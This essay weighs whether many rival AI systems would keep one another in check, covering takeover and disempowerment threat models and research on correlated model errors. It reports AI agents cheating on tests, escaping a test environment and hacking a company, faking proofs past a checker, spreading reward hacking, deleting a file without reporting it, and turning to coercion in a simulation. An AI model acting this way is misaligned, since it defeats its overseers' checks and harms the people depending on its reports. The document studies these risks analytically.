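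Private keys also determine who can command a machine, and the holder may be dangerous. "Killer AI is already here, and it's called drones", Srinivasan wrote in 2025, adding that every country was pursuing it. Keys can stop one AI from seizing every army's drones, but they don't protect people from attacks by a drone's rightful owner.

### Lost jobs or lost habitat

Labenz's comparison with species that lose their habitat fits neither of Srinivasan's two answers about the actuator. People clear the land with ordinary ploughs and bulldozers as part of their jobs, and they need not wish the animals any harm. Labenz thought humans might lose their place in a similar way, as AIs learned to run more and more of production and exchange information in forms that people can't easily read. He didn't predict this, but considered it likely enough to take very seriously.

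Srinivasan restated the worry as AI making more and more people economically marginal or unnecessary, and said he thought something like that would happen. He denied only that it amounted to extinction. He said that about 40% of Americans worked in farming in 1900, and that nearly all of those jobs disappeared while the country carried on. He said doctors and lawyers would be next, and he seemed to look forward to it.

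The farmers' children found work in factories and offices because there was still plenty that machines couldn't do. Srinivasan's comparison holds only if the same is true after AI, and the chess and diagnosis examples are reasons to doubt it. The shortage of robots protects people somewhat, since somebody still has to dig the ore and repair the power lines. But Srinivasan never claimed this would last. He told Labenz that an AI at the centre of a civilisation might one day coordinate everyone around it, and his 2025 essay concedes that all four of its constraints may be overcome.

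## Would many rival AIs keep one another in check?

If AIs stop needing people, Srinivasan's argument depends entirely on rival blocs balancing one another. He argues that a strong AI gives its owner an advantage only while others lack one. When he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution, he listed the spread of AI and the shift of power that comes with it among the changes he thought were "fine".

### How a balance could work

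A leader that can beat any single rival may still lose to several at once. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, an empire's lead helps it grow faster, and against computer opponents it usually goes on to win. Human opponents see this coming, stop fighting one another and gang up on the leader.

If the strengths of allies simply add up, k equal rivals can together match a leader up to k times as strong as each of them, or log₂(k) doublings ahead. Four rivals, for example, could hold back a leader two doublings ahead. If capability doubles every 5.5 months, that is a lead of eleven months, much longer than the present gaps between the top companies. But if capability doubles every month, the lead is only two months.

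Real alliances are weaker than this. The rivals have to notice the leader's strength in time, which is hard when laboratories keep their best models private. Each rival would also prefer that the others take the risks, and the leader can offer one of them a deal to stay out. Still, a leader trying to rule the world would find a coalition harder to defeat than its nearest competitor alone.

A balance might also restrain a rogue AI that nobody controls. Every human society has some violent criminals, but it survives because everyone else has far more resources and mostly cooperates. The same could be true of AIs if most of them behave well and attacking is no easier than defending. If attacking is much easier, one rogue could do enormous damage even if it were badly outnumbered.

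The third advantage is that developers can learn from mistakes instead of having to succeed on the first attempt. In a world of many AIs, a faulty one does limited harm, and its developers can improve the next version. Alignment has improved this way so far. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have made GPT-4 behave well, because they had not yet studied the models that led up to it.

But defences strong enough to stop any AI from taking over the world would also stop a well-behaved AI from disarming its dangerous rivals, and everyone would have to live with the worst of them indefinitely.

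Srinivasan's own phrase for this world, "war of the gods", is worrying. He suggested that the AIs might be good at coordinating the people who take instructions from them, so those people would presumably do much of the fighting. They might also suffer more lasting harm than the AIs, as in the *Iliad*, where men die in battle but the war god Ares is healed at once after a Greek warrior wounds him.

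A balance of power can work as its supporters say it will and still not prevent a catastrophe. In Europe, coalitions stopped Napoleon and later stopped Germany twice, so no single power ever ruled the whole continent, but the two world wars still killed tens of millions of people.

Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for Srinivasan's claim, because the great powers have avoided a direct major war since 1945. But only nine states have these weapons. All nine have cities that could be destroyed in retaliation, and each can expect its victim to know who fired the missile. Deterrence would be much less reliable with thousands of owners, some of them anonymous or willing to die.

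### One attacker in a hundred

Nick Bostrom described that danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would use it, and no government could monitor every home where one might be built.

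Bostrom hypothesises that technology will eventually reach a point at which civilisation will very probably be devastated unless it has become far better at preventing attacks and governing itself globally. AI could bring that point closer by helping people design weapons they could not have designed alone.

Nathan Labenz makes the same objection to Srinivasan's mechanism when he compares strong AI for everyone to a virus laboratory in every home. If everyone has a strong AI, nobody has an advantage over anyone else, but a virus does harm even when everyone can make one. If my neighbour releases a virus, being able to release another doesn't help me.

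If N owners act independently and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given period, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, the risk is about 3% for three owners, just under 10% for ten, and 63% for a hundred.

If defence stops a fraction d of attempts, each actor's chance of success falls from p to p(1 − d). With a hundred actors, stopping 90% of attempts cuts the risk from 63% to about 10%, and stopping 99% cuts it to 1%. Defence would have to stop about 97% of attempts to make the risk from a hundred actors as low as the risk from three with no defence.

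The 1% is only an illustration, and the actors are not independent. Fear of retaliation might bring p close to zero for most governments, but it would do little to deter a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. One successful attack could also prompt others. Still, the sum shows why giving many actors a dangerous ability is different from letting two or three rivals have it. Srinivasan's case for an American and a Chinese AI doesn't automatically extend to giving everyone a copy.

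*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay linked to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds technology projects, accepts that the spread of biological and cyber weapons is a serious danger of a world with many AIs. It proposes better defences, such as seL4, a small operating-system core. Each part of a system built on seL4 can reach only the memory and other parts it has explicit permission to use, so an intruder who breaks into one part does not gain access to the rest. The designers of seL4 proved this isolation mathematically, and systems that used seL4 withstood a hacking challenge run by DARPA, the American military research agency.

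Srinivasan's mechanism is more plausible in computing than in biology. Companies can update software defences almost at once, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and injected into a billion people while the virus continues to spread.

The essay also has a good argument against the obvious alternative, Bostrom's remedy of putting one authority in charge. The competition to lead such an authority would favour ruthless people, and the authority's mistakes would affect everyone. Even trying to create it could cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent, because rivals who thought one project was about to take over the world might attack first.

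### Losing without a fight

People could also lose control without any attack. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined software that lets companies run with almost no human managers. Companies that use it outcompete the rest and increasingly trade with one another, in ways too fast and complex for shareholders and regulators to follow. By then people depend on what these companies make, so nobody dares to shut them down. Their industry slowly uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

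No AI in Critch's story rebels, and replacing any one company would not help, because its replacement would face the same pressure. Economists and AI researchers call such situations multipolar traps, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others are doing, and all end up worse off. For example, a laboratory that requires a person to read every line its agents write will fall behind one that doesn't.

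*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extended the argument to governments and culture in 2025. States and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AIs do the work and pay the taxes, a government loses much of its reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Governments funded by oil revenue already tend to be less accountable to their citizens. People might still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect each loss of influence to make the others harder to reverse, since a rich AI-run economy can also shape the laws and the news.

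Competition could weaken even AIs that start with good goals. Suppose one AI-run company puts all its income into growth and doubles in size every year, while another spends part of its income on helping people and grows by 90% a year. After 50 years, the first is 13 times as large as the second. In a slower economy, where the two grow by 10% and 9% a year, the first would be only 1.6 times as large. So the faster AI makes the economy grow, the sooner a company that spends money on helping people falls far behind one that doesn't.

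A reasonable reply is that people will own the companies and can make rules for them. If every company has to spend the same share on people, the generous ones are at no disadvantage. A single country can do this through ordinary taxation, but rival blocs would need an agreement that all of them keep. Srinivasan has given a strong reason to doubt that they would. He argued that a policy for the whole world needs "guys with guns who enforce that policy", and that other tribes have guns too. An authority strong enough to tax every bloc would also be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton.

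*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AIs could get people out of such traps without a central authority. Making a deal takes time and money, because people have to find partners, negotiate terms and go to court if someone cheats. Personal AI assistants could do most of this quickly and cheaply. Programs that can read one another's code might also check beforehand whether the other side will keep its promise, which people cannot do. If that worked for governments too, rival blocs might agree to limits that they would not trust each other to respect today.

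### Whose side the AIs would take

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, thinks AIs' ability to read one another's code is a threat. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers he published in 2022, he imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thought they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They could work out from one another's code who would keep a bargain, and people couldn't take part because they can't reliably understand such code.

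Rival AIs might prefer a deal to a war. Suppose two equally strong AIs are competing for resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 40. Each can expect 30 on average from fighting but 50 from an even split. They have no reason to give people a share unless people can add to the total or make trouble if left out. If Yudkowsky is right, setting AIs against one another protects people only until the AIs become good enough at bargaining.

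Current models don't seem to form such alliances by default. Developers usually have one agent direct the others rather than have them all work as equals. It's also unclear whether copies of a model treat one another's tasks as their own. Even a company with a million copies of one AI may therefore have a million workers with separate assignments, who could run into the same problems as people do.

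An incident in 2026 partly supports this view. A group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The agents exchanged ideas on a message board. One wrote in its reasoning that helping another agent would not advance its own task, but that the group might find a method everyone could use. Some also came to suspect an impostor among them.

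So these agents helped one another because they might benefit, not out of loyalty. Yudkowsky's alliance requires no other motive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. It suggests that most of the agents that found the message board were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may not have been typical.

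Other agents have objected to cheating. tbreak describes an experiment in which a swarm of agents was proving mathematical statements. The swarm had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent discovered how to get fake proofs past the automatic checker. Once the trick was in the shared library, the agents cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers: they audited the fakes, warned the others, filed complaints or refused to take part. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement. AIs can evidently be willing to check one another, but a balance also requires the honest ones to have the power to stop the rest.

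### Rivals with the same faults

A balance between AIs also depends on them failing at different times and in different ways, because if one misbehaves, the others have to notice and not do the same. Rival companies train their AIs on much of the same text with similar methods, and some train on the outputs of their competitors' models, so the AIs may have the same blind spots.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues tested whether more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*,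 by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that errors become more alike as models improve, and that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves.

Models also give similar answers to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, also from 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers called time a river or a weaver. These results concern knowledge and style, and two AIs that make the same mistake in chemistry could still have opposing goals. But an AI is less useful for catching another's errors if it would have made the same ones.

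Bad behaviour can also spread from one AI to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

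The share of agents that cheated rose from 7% when they worked alone to 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated themselves.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated when a warning came before the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it came afterwards.

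However, these agents worked in teams, not as rivals, and 16,129 of them ran on one OpenAI model. The only Anthropic model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a fault can spread among one bloc's AIs than of whether it would spread to another bloc's.

A model that behaves well alongside agents of the same model may behave differently alongside others. Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026) summarises a simulation in which Claude agents committed no crimes when they were alone but turned to coercion when they shared a world with other companies' models. This was one company's test in an artificial world, and it is weaker evidence than Vaid's controlled experiments.

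The best evidence that rival AIs differ comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 ordinary tasks and counted how often each cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent told to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

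| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the company that made a model is a poor predictor of how often it cheats. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. This is a problem for Srinivasan's decentralised camp, which relies on such models.

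The AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability, using an AI monitor that may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder, every leading model the institute examined tried to cheat, but in different ways. GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers, while Claude models bypassed the restrictions of their test environment. The institute attributed much of this to how companies had trained the models. That is encouraging because companies can change their training, though they can also copy one another's mistakes.

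Two AIs that cheat at different rates may still cheat in the same situations. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0%, faced the same tasks. If their failures were independent, both would cheat in about 0.3% of runs (4.1% × 8.0%). If Fable cheated only when Neon did too, both would cheat in 4.1%, about twelve times as often. The published rates fit either case, and the difference matters greatly if one AI is meant to guard against the other.

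Gray Swan measured how agents behave on tasks for their users, and Vaid measured how teammates influence one another. Neither tested whether AIs from rival blocs would restrain each other with real power at stake. In both studies, people also understood the tasks well enough to say what counted as cheating. If AIs were far more capable than people, people might have to ask another AI to judge that.
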